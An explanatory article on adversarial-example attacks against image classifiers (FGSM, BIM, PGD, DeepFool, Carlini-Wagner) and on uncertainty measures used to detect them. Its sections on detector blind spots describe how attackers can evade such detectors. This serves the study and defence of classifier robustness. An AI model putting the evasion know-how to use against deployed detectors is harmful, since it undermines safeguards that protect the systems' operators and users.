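# Uncertainty patterns of adversarial examples and the blind spots of detectors

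## Adversarial examples, common attacks and detectors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though it labelled the original correctly. Most research uses neural networks that classify images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a barely visible change to an image could make a network give it a label they chose. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none.

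Theorists are still studying why adversarial examples exist, in recent work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Getting classifiers to label these inputs correctly has proved hard, so researchers have also built detectors that try to catch and reject them. Many detectors rely on signs that the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

### The classifier and its boundary

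An image classifier takes in pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest $F_i$. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −1 give outputs of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Researchers call these outputs probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that predictions with an output of 70% are right 70% of the time.

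An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest probability. Crossing it changes the label. Close to the boundary, the top two probabilities are almost equal. Further in, the gap between them usually grows, at a rate that depends on the network.

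Papers differ on whether to call an altered image adversarial if the classifier still labels it correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called every image produced by an attack adversarial, though they noted that none of the attacks they described was guaranteed to succeed. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, reserved the word for inputs whose label changes. They called any input the classifier labels correctly a benign example, so an image can be both altered and benign. The second usage is more helpful for studying uncertainty because it separates what was done to the input from how the classifier labeled it.

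### Limits on the size of a change

Researchers usually use one of three distances to measure how much the altered pixels differ from the originals. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and L-infinity is the largest difference at any single pixel.

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 distances can rank the same changes to an image differently. In a greyscale digit of 784 pixels (28 by 28), changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three. The first change is therefore a tenth the size of the second by L-infinity, but about 78 times as large by L1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, conceded that no such distance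 perfectly measures what people see as similar, but used these distances because other researchers did.

An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest distance it may move an image from the original. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors with L1 budgets from 5 to 40, L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2, and L-infinity budgets from about 0.03 to 0.5. The largest L-infinity budget is somewhat questionable, because changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and misclassifying such an image is not much of a defect.

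Small budgets are enough, though, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why with a simple argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. With 150,000 inputs (a small colour photograph), an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by more than 10, which is a large change for a logit. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

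### Five attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature all use gradients. They compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output, then change the image accordingly. They differ in their attack objective, the quantity they maximise or minimise. A common objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so a higher loss means a worse mistake.

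The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss $J$ once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step at a smaller size, each time recomputing the gradient and clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one intensity level out of 255 per step and used enough steps for the image to reach the ε limit.

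Projected gradient descent (PGD) works almost identically but starts from a random point inside the allowed region. After each step, it projects the image back to the nearest allowed point. A user can restart it many times and keep the worst result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

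*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary. At each step, the attack treats the classifier as linear around the current image, computes the shortest move to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and makes the move. For a two-class linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest move is exactly $-f(x)\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$ and one step is enough, but a real network needs several. Because the procedure tends to converge onto the boundary, where the classes tie, the attack lengthens the final change by 2% to cross it.

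The Carlini–Wagner attack puts size and error into one sum. For a wrong target class $t$ it searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

where the $Z$ are the logits for $x'$. The left-hand term is the squared L2 distance, and the right-hand term falls as the target class gains on its strongest rival. A binary search finds a suitable weight $c$. The setting κ fixes how large a lead is worth having: with κ at zero the attack gains nothing by pushing on once the target class is level with its rival, and with a high κ it keeps going until the target class is well ahead.

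### Where an attack stops

Adversarial attacks trade off increasing the model's error against keeping the change to the input small. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) groups attacks by how they handle this trade-off. Minimum-distance attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, BIM and PGD, try to maximize the error while keeping the change within ε.

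Terminology in the literature can be confusing. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses "minimum-confidence" for fixed-budget attacks, while *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses "maximum-confidence" for the same family. The first term refers to the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and the second to its confidence in the wrong one. "Boundary" is also ambiguous. Fixed-budget attacks typically end on the boundary of the region allowed by ε, which is unrelated to the decision boundary they may have crossed long before.

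A classifier's uncertainty on an adversarial example depends on how far the example lies past the decision boundary. A minimum-distance attack ends just over the boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie, so the classifier should look unsure. A fixed-budget attack can end deep in the wrong region, depending on the budget ε and the attack. If ε is barely enough to reach the boundary, PGD will also end beside it, and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, may not cross it at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled the classifier on 90% of images. FGSM's changes were still about five times as large on average as those of DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, and more than ten times as large on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

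The Carlini–Wagner attack can fall on either side of this division, depending on its confidence parameter κ. At a high κ it no longer finds the smallest change, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out, and it makes the classifier confidently wrong instead. A claim that a detector catches Carlini–Wagner therefore means little without the κ used in the test.

### Detectors and their errors

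A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as adversarial when the score exceeds a threshold. It can err by letting an adversarial example through (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging an ordinary input (a false alarm, or false positive). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

When adversarial examples are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the attacks it catches. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-implemented two detectors that do well on handwritten digits and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, although the detectors' designers had made no claims about that dataset. To catch 70% of the adversarial examples, the detectors had to flag 40% of the clean images. If 10 inputs in 10,000 were adversarial, a detector with these rates would catch 7 of them and raise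 3,996 false alarms.

Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. Guessing gives 50%. A value well below 50% means that the detector tends to rate adversarial examples as more normal than clean inputs.

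A second figure, which Granese and colleagues report beside the AUROC, is the false positive rate at 95% detection. To compute it one sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of adversarial examples, and counts the share of clean inputs that it then flags. Suppose a detector gives these scores to 20 adversarial examples and 10 clean images:

| Score | Adversarial examples | Clean images |
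|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Pairing each of the 20 adversarial examples with each of the 10 clean images gives 200 pairs. The 18 highest-scoring adversarial examples score higher than all 10 clean images, which accounts for 180 pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than six clean images, and the one at 0.1 scores higher than none. The adversarial example therefore has the higher score in 186 of the 200 pairs, an AUROC of 93%. To detect 95% of the adversarial examples, or 19 of the 20, the threshold has to drop to 0.4, where the detector also flags four of the 10 clean images, a false positive rate of 40%. At 90% detection, there would be no false positives. A high AUROC can therefore hide a small group of adversarial examples that do not look like the rest.

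Results also depend on which inputs are counted. Granese and colleagues discard altered images that fail to fool the classifier and measure false alarms only on unaltered images. So neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate includes altered but benign images.

### What the detector has seen and what the attacker knows

Some detectors learn from attack data. Their designers run an attack on many images and train a second model to tell the attacked images from the originals. Other detectors learn only from clean data and flag whatever differs from it. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports that detectors trained on attacks usually score better but may miss kinds of attack absent from their training. However, the paper's own detector, trained only on clean data, caught 95.7% of adversarial examples on average and beat every other detector in the comparison.

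A test also has to specify what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the network's design, and so builds a substitute model and attacks that, because adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

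A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place but has no access to the trained model. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's full specification and can add evading it to the attack objective. A detector should at least withstand zero-knowledge attacks, but when Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors in 2017, six did markedly worse against such attacks than reported. All ten failed against perfect-knowledge attacks, though two did make the attacker's job harder on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

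Uncertainty is a natural candidate for such a property, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues generated adversarial examples with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and two software-testing tools, and found that most left the classifier unsure. But in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used plain FGSM to fool a digit classifier on 89.4% of altered images, and the classifier's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. It is therefore unclear whether adversarial examples in general share a sign of uncertainty, or only those that common attacks happen to produce. If only common attacks produce it, an attacker can evade a detector built on that sign, without knowing the detector exists, by using an attack that stops at a different point.

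## Measuring how unsure a classifier is about one input

A classifier can be unsure about an input because its top two classes are nearly tied, or because small changes to the network would change its answer. Researchers can measure a near-tie by running the network once, but they measure sensitivity to changes by running many slightly different versions of it. The two kinds of uncertainty often but not always occur together, and the measures can rank the same two images in opposite orders.

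### The gap between the top two classes

The prediction confidence score (PCS) is the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up:

$$\mathrm{PCS}(x) = F_a - F_b$$

Here $a$ is the class with the largest softmax output for the image $x$, and $b$ is the class with the second largest. For the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and −1, the PCS is about 0.45. The PCS is 0 on the decision boundary and approaches 1 as the probability of class $a$ approaches 1.

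Zhang and colleagues treat PCS as a stand-in for distance to the decision boundary, but it is a loose one because it measures a gap in probability, not how far the image would have to move. Doubling all three logits would raise the PCS from 0.45 to 0.76 without changing any label or the boundary. Practitioners often rescale logits this way through temperature scaling, which divides all of them by one number, chosen on held-out data so that the probabilities better match how often the classifier is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes it as a strong correction that takes little extra effort and preserves accuracy. Because of such rescaling, a PCS of 0.6 has no fixed meaning across classifiers.

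### Averaging over plausible networks

Training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. These alternatives should mostly agree on images like those in the training set, and may disagree elsewhere. The Bayesian approach is to average the predictions of all possible settings, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data $D$:

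$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

Here $\omega$ is a setting of the weights, and the posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$ is its plausibility given $D$. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it with an average over $T$ sampled settings.

Monte Carlo dropout takes these samples from a trained network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which stops them from relying too much on one another. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on at prediction time, each run acts as a sample from an approximate posterior.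 To measure uncertainty about an image, one runs the network on it $T$ times, with different units switched off each time, and compares the $T$ sets of probabilities.

The approximation is crude because every run uses the same trained weights with some parts missing, so the runs are highly correlated. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the runs stay close to a single solution and tend to understate uncertainty, especially on inputs far from the training data.

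Deep ensembles, the main alternative, consist of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. These networks tend to reach quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty, although their advantage narrows once each network's probabilities are well calibrated. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but its $T$ runs make every prediction slower.

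Typical dropout uncertainty also varies widely between networks. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, ran several classifiers 100 times on each input and measured the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability. A cell-type classifier was 98–99% accurate on balanced data, yet its median standard deviation was 0.14 to 0.22. For classifiers of genetic sequences, the median ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. A threshold that suits one network may therefore flag every input or none on another.

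### Counting the labels

The simplest way to summarise the dropout runs is to count their labels. Let $n_c$ be the number of runs whose top class is $c$, and let $c_0$ be the label from the unmodified network, with dropout off. The variation ratio (VR) and the variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO) are

$$\mathrm{VR} = 1 - \frac{\max_c n_c}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{VRO} = 1 - \frac{n_{c_0}}{T}$$

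VR is the share of runs whose label differs from the most common label, and VRO is the share whose label differs from the unmodified network's label. The two are equal when the most common label is also the unmodified network's label, as it is for most ordinary images. Otherwise VRO is at least as large as VR, because no label occurs in more runs than the most common one.

The gap between VR and VRO is widest when the unmodified network is wrong and every dropout run is right. All the runs then give the same label, so VR is 0 and the prediction looks perfectly certain. But dropping units has changed the network's original label in every run, so VRO is 1.

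Suppose, for example, that a classifier outputs a wrong label only when ten particular units are all active, and the correct label otherwise. If dropout switches off each unit with probability one half, all ten stay on in one run in 1,024, so VRO is about 0.999 and VR about 0.001. With a dropout rate of 10%, all ten stay on in about 35% of runs, so VRO falls to 0.65 and VR rises to 0.35. The image and the trained weights are the same in both cases, so a VRO figure is hard to interpret without the dropout rate.

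PCS comes only from the unmodified network, so it can disagree with either ratio. In the ten-unit example, the wrong class could win by a wide or narrow margin. Zhang and colleagues found that PCS and VRO were the best of their measures at separating adversarial from benign examples. They use the two together because PCS describes one run and VRO measures how stable that run's label is when the network is changed. A deep ensemble has no original network, so VRO has no exact counterpart there unless the user picks one network as the reference.

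VR is computed from the predicted labels alone, without their probabilities. It is 0 whether all 100 runs give (0.51, 0.49) or all 100 give (0.99, 0.01).

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy uses the probabilities themselves. For a set of class probabilities $p$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Measured with natural logarithms, the maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

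Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes, whereas PCS depends only on the two highest. Suppose a ten-class classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes on one image. On a second image, it gives one class 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The first prediction has a PCS of 0 and an entropy of 0.693, and the second has a PCS of 0.44 and an entropy of 1.79. The classifier is therefore less sure about the first image as measured by PCS, but less sure about the second as measured by entropy.

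Predictive entropy applies the formula to the average of the dropout runs. If $p_t$ is the set of probabilities from run $t$, then

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \mathrm{PE} = H(\bar p)$$

Averaging the runs hides how much their predictions differ. For example, if two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is 0.693. The entropy is also 0.693 if both runs give (0.5, 0.5), so it can't distinguish two networks that confidently predict different classes from two that both find either class equally likely.

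Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a coin flip, where even a perfect model can only assign each side a probability of 50%. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is a similar case. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data do not fully determine the network's weights, so plausible networks give different answers. More training data should reduce this uncertainty.

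The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring extra features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though people often call it irreducible. For example, a second photograph from another angle might settle what an ambiguous picture shows. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features.

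Mutual information is the usual measure of the epistemic part. It subtracts the average entropy of the single runs from the predictive entropy:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The table applies the formula to pairs of runs.

| Outputs of the two runs | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single runs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
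| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The name "mutual information" refers to how much the true label would reveal about the weights. Suppose the networks that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equally plausible at first. If the true label is class 1, one network becomes nine times as plausible as the other. The entropy over which network is right falls from 0.693 to 0.325, and the drop of 0.368 is the mutual information. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), the label favours neither, and the mutual information is zero.

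An equivalent formula averages how far each run lies from the mean prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Mutual information is never negative because the divergence is never negative. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) takes this form as a sign that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Someone who considers every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally likely for a yes-or-no question seems to know nothing, but the mutual information is only 28% of its maximum. It reaches the maximum for someone who knows that the answer is completely determined but not which way, even though that person knows more.

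The objection is serious for anyone who wants an accurate measure of ignorance. It matters less for a detector, which only needs to score adversarial examples higher than clean inputs. Still, low mutual information does not establish that the network has learned from similar images. The second row of the table shows that runs can choose different labels and still produce very little mutual information if each run gives the two labels nearly equal probabilities.

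Smith and Gal point out another limit. Entropy cannot be negative, so the term that the formula subtracts is at least zero, and therefore

$$\mathrm{MI} \leq \mathrm{PE}$$

A confident average prediction thus forces mutual information to be low. If the average of the runs is (0.99, 0.01), the predictive entropy is 0.056, and mutual information can be no higher. Smith and Gal note that attacks lower this limit as a side effect, because raising the probability of the wrong class lowers the predictive entropy.

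However, the ceiling depends on the average of the dropout runs, not on the unmodified network. An attack aimed only at the unmodified network could bring that network's PCS close to 1 while the dropout runs still disagree. The inequality also means that, at the same threshold, predictive entropy flags every input that mutual information flags. But mutual information raises fewer false alarms on images that are merely ambiguous.

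### Softmax variance

Several early detectors used the variance of the class probabilities across the dropout runs instead. With $C$ classes, and $p_{tc}$ for the probability of class $c$ in run $t$, softmax variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(p_{tc} - \bar p_c\right)^2$$

Smith and Gal called this measure somewhat ad hoc and set out to explain why it works fairly well. They began by writing mutual information class by class:

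$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}\log p_{tc} - \bar p_c \log \bar p_c\right)$$

They then replaced each logarithm with the first term of its Taylor series around 1, $\log p \approx p - 1$. This turns $p \log p$ into $p^2 - p$. The terms in $p$ cancel, because $\bar p_c$ is by definition the average of the $p_{tc}$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}^2 - \bar p_c^2\right) = C\,\hat\sigma^2$$

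Up to the constant $C$, softmax variance is therefore the leading term in this expansion of mutual information.

The approximation $\log p \approx p - 1$ is good only when $p$ is near 1, though. At $p = 0.1$ the logarithm is −2.3 and the approximation gives −0.9. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, avoid this by expanding the entropy around the mean prediction, which gives a different weighting:

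$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}$$

Dividing by the mean gives more weight to changes in improbable classes. Toure and Stephens argue that this extra weight is necessary because the variance of a probability with mean $\mu$ cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$. For example, a class with an average probability of 1% has a variance below 0.01, however much the networks' predictions differ.

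The difference is large when predictions are confident:

| Outputs of the two runs | Summed variance ($C\hat\sigma^2$) | Toure and Stephens's approximation | Exact mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0002 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 |

The last two rows have the same variance, but their mutual information differs by a factor of 35. Smith and Gal's derivation explains why the two measures often rise and fall together, but they are not interchangeable, particularly on adversarial examples that the network classifies confidently.

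Variance is also a measure of uncertainty in its own right. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive uncertainty measures from the penalty used to score a forecast. A logarithmic penalty gives entropy and mutual information. Squared error (the Brier score) splits uncertainty differently, and the epistemic part is exactly the summed variance. In their experiments, mutual information was the best measure for spotting inputs unlike the training data, a task related to but distinct from detecting adversarial examples.

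### Ambiguous images and unnatural ones

To test whether mutual information ignores ambiguity, Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first mixed their pixels, which superimposes two faint digits and produces an image unlike anything in the training data. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Mixing the lists for two digits and rebuilding an image from the mixture tends to give a single, plausible digit that could belong to either class.

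Predictive entropy rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along the autoencoder blends but peaked in the middle of the pixel blends. Smith and Gal then took 3,000 random halfway blends between digits of different classes. The two kinds of blend had clearly different distributions of mutual information, but entropy did not separate them.

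They also compressed each digit to two numbers so they could map the images and measure uncertainty at every point. Near the boundaries between classes, where the rebuilt images were ambiguous digits, entropy was high but mutual information was low.

The experiment is good evidence that the two measures respond to different things, at least for a dropout network on simple digits. Smith and Gal acknowledge that it relies on the assumption that the autoencoder produces natural-looking images. It includes no adversarial examples, so extending the result from unnatural blends to attacks requires their further hypothesis that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, in regions where the network has to extrapolate. The pixel blends are also harmless, so a detector that flagged them would raise false alarms.

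Other methods also separate the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes increasingly close to a square. A near-square is ambiguous, so the aleatoric part should rise, and with a deep ensemble it did. With a Laplace approximation, which samples weights from a bell curve centred on one trained network, most of the added uncertainty appeared in the mutual information and the aleatoric part barely changed. The two tests differed only in how they produced the sampled networks.

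Noisy labels can have a similar effect. Saran and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which of six proteins binds to a DNA sequence, after swapping half the labels between two of the proteins. The runs disagreed more after the swap, even though swapped labels are aleatoric noise, which should ideally produce the same even split between the two classes in every run. With Monte Carlo dropout, the typical standard deviation rose about 70-fold for the two affected classes and about threefold for the rest. Mutual information also rose for the affected classes. Saran and colleagues suggest that the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

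Errors also occur in the other direction. When Wimmer and colleagues gave their image classifiers more training data, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three out of four cases, although the data was no less noisy. Some of the apparent ambiguity in the images was due to a shortage of training data, which mutual information had failed to capture.

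## The uncertainty pattern of common attacks

Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of several image classifiers on adversarial examples from common attacks. Most of these examples had a low PCS and a high VRO, while benign examples had the reverse. They call these two combinations the common patterns. The finding holds for the attacks as they ran them, but much of the pattern arises because the software they used stopped each attack at or soon after the label changed.

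### Networks, attacks and testing tools

The study covers four convolutional networks. LeNet-5 classifies handwritten digits from MNIST; NIN and ResNet-20 classify small photographs from CIFAR-10; and MobileNet classifies photographs from ImageNet. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons and MobileNet almost 39,000. Test accuracy was 99.0% for LeNet-5, 88.2% for NIN and 86.9% for ResNet-20. For MobileNet, Zhang and colleagues report only that the correct class was among the five most probable for 87.1% of images (top-5 accuracy).

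For each network, they took 9,000 test images that it labelled correctly and used each of FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to alter every one, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples. That description can't be exactly right for CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test images. At the stated accuracies, NIN labels 8,820 of them correctly and ResNet-20 labels 8,690. The shortfall is too small to affect the main result.

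They also ran two software-testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz. Both are fuzzers, which repeatedly alter inputs at random and keep the alterations that exercise new parts of the program, here a neural network. They ran DeepHunter with two definitions of "new". Neuron coverage (NC) counts the neurons whose activation has passed a threshold. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's activation range into sections, 1,000 in this case, and counts the sections that some input has reached.

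Each tool started from 500 benign images and ran for 5,000 iterations. TensorFuzz found the fewest adversarial examples of any run, 1,436 for LeNet-5, and DeepHunter with NC found the most, 20,541 for MobileNet. That is about 41 per starting image, so many of them must be closely related.

### Which measure separates best

Zhang and colleagues compared five measures of uncertainty by computing how well each one separated the 9,000 benign examples from the 9,000 adversarial examples of each attack, measured by AUROC. They used 50 dropout runs per image for MNIST and 100 for the other datasets. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across attacks, in per cent. DeepFool on MobileNet has a separate line because it was the exception.

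| Network and attacks | PCS | VRO | VR | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, all four | 99–100 | 98–99 | 90–96 | 83–90 | 82–87 |
| NIN, all four | 99–100 | 99 | 88–94 | 86–92 | 86–92 |
| ResNet-20, all four | 99–100 | 97–98 | 86–91 | 84–88 | 85–88 |
| MobileNet, all but DeepFool | 97–100 | 84–88 | 83–86 | 68–73 | 67–72 |
| MobileNet, DeepFool | 79 | 77 | 77 | 74 | 72 |

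PCS ranked first in all 16 pairings of network and attack, followed by VRO and then VR. Predictive entropy and mutual information were always within three points of each other. Mutual information is designed to exclude ambiguity, but this gave it no advantage.

VRO beat VR by up to 12 points (for Carlini–Wagner on ResNet-20). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to images on which the dropout runs agree with one another but disagree with the unmodified network, which raises VRO but not VR.

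The dropout measures did much worse on MobileNet, where even VRO stayed below 88%. PCS remained above 96% there for three of the attacks but fell to 79.4% for DeepFool. So in about one pair in five, the adversarial example had a wider gap between its top two classes than the benign image. The difference must come from DeepFool's adversarial examples, since the same 9,000 benign images were easy to tell from the other attacks' output.

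All these figures probably overstate somewhat how well the measures work, because every benign example was an unaltered image that the network labelled correctly. In practice, a detector would also receive clean images that the network mislabels (about one in eight for NIN and ResNet-20) and altered images that it still labels correctly. Many of these probably lie close to a decision boundary and also have a low PCS. Zhang and colleagues did not compute an AUROC for the testing tools.

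### The four corners

PCS and VRO describe different things, so Zhang and colleagues plotted them against each other and named the four corners of the plane by two letters, PCS first:

| Corner | PCS | VRO | What the classifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LH | low | high | The top two classes nearly tie, and most dropout runs change the label |
| HL | high | low | One class leads clearly, and most runs keep the label |
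| HH | high | high | One class leads clearly, but most runs change the label |
| LL | low | low | The top two classes nearly tie, yet most runs keep the label |

Each corner can hold adversarial or benign examples, which makes eight combinations. The two common patterns are adversarial examples in LH and benign examples in HL. Zhang and colleagues call the other six uncommon because existing tools seldom produce them, not because they are rare in the world. They later built a search tool called KuK to find inputs with these uncommon patterns.

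They also set cut-offs for the corners. A PCS below 0.3 counts as low and one above 0.7 as high, while for VRO the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. These cut-offs are not independent evidence for the pattern, because Zhang and colleagues chose them after looking at the group means, which were as follows (PCS / VRO):

| Inputs | LeNet-5 | NIN | ResNet-20 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.990 / 0.312 | 0.953 / 0.054 | 0.945 / 0.072 | 0.788 / 0.337 |
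| BIM | 0.018 / 0.733 | 0.007 / 0.777 | 0.005 / 0.865 | 0.002 / 0.679 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.002 / 0.735 | 0.013 / 0.777 | 0.016 / 0.869 | 0.085 / 0.652 |
| DeepFool | 0.186 / 0.697 | 0.027 / 0.720 | 0.023 / 0.850 | 0.415 / 0.596 |
| FGSM | 0.012 / 0.716 | 0.083 / 0.679 | 0.096 / 0.828 | 0.059 / 0.696 |
| DeepHunter (KMNC) | 0.561 / 0.631 | 0.571 / 0.380 | 0.548 / 0.398 | 0.601 / 0.454 |
| DeepHunter (NC) | 0.592 / 0.625 | 0.608 / 0.352 | 0.574 / 0.388 | 0.659 / 0.451 |
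| TensorFuzz | 0.579 / 0.630 | 0.384 / 0.615 | 0.392 / 0.457 | 0.614 / 0.551 |

The means for benign images all fall in HL, and those for attacks all fall in LH except DeepFool on MobileNet, which meets neither cut-off. On ResNet-20, the gap between the top two classes averages 0.945 for benign images and 0.016 for Carlini–Wagner images.

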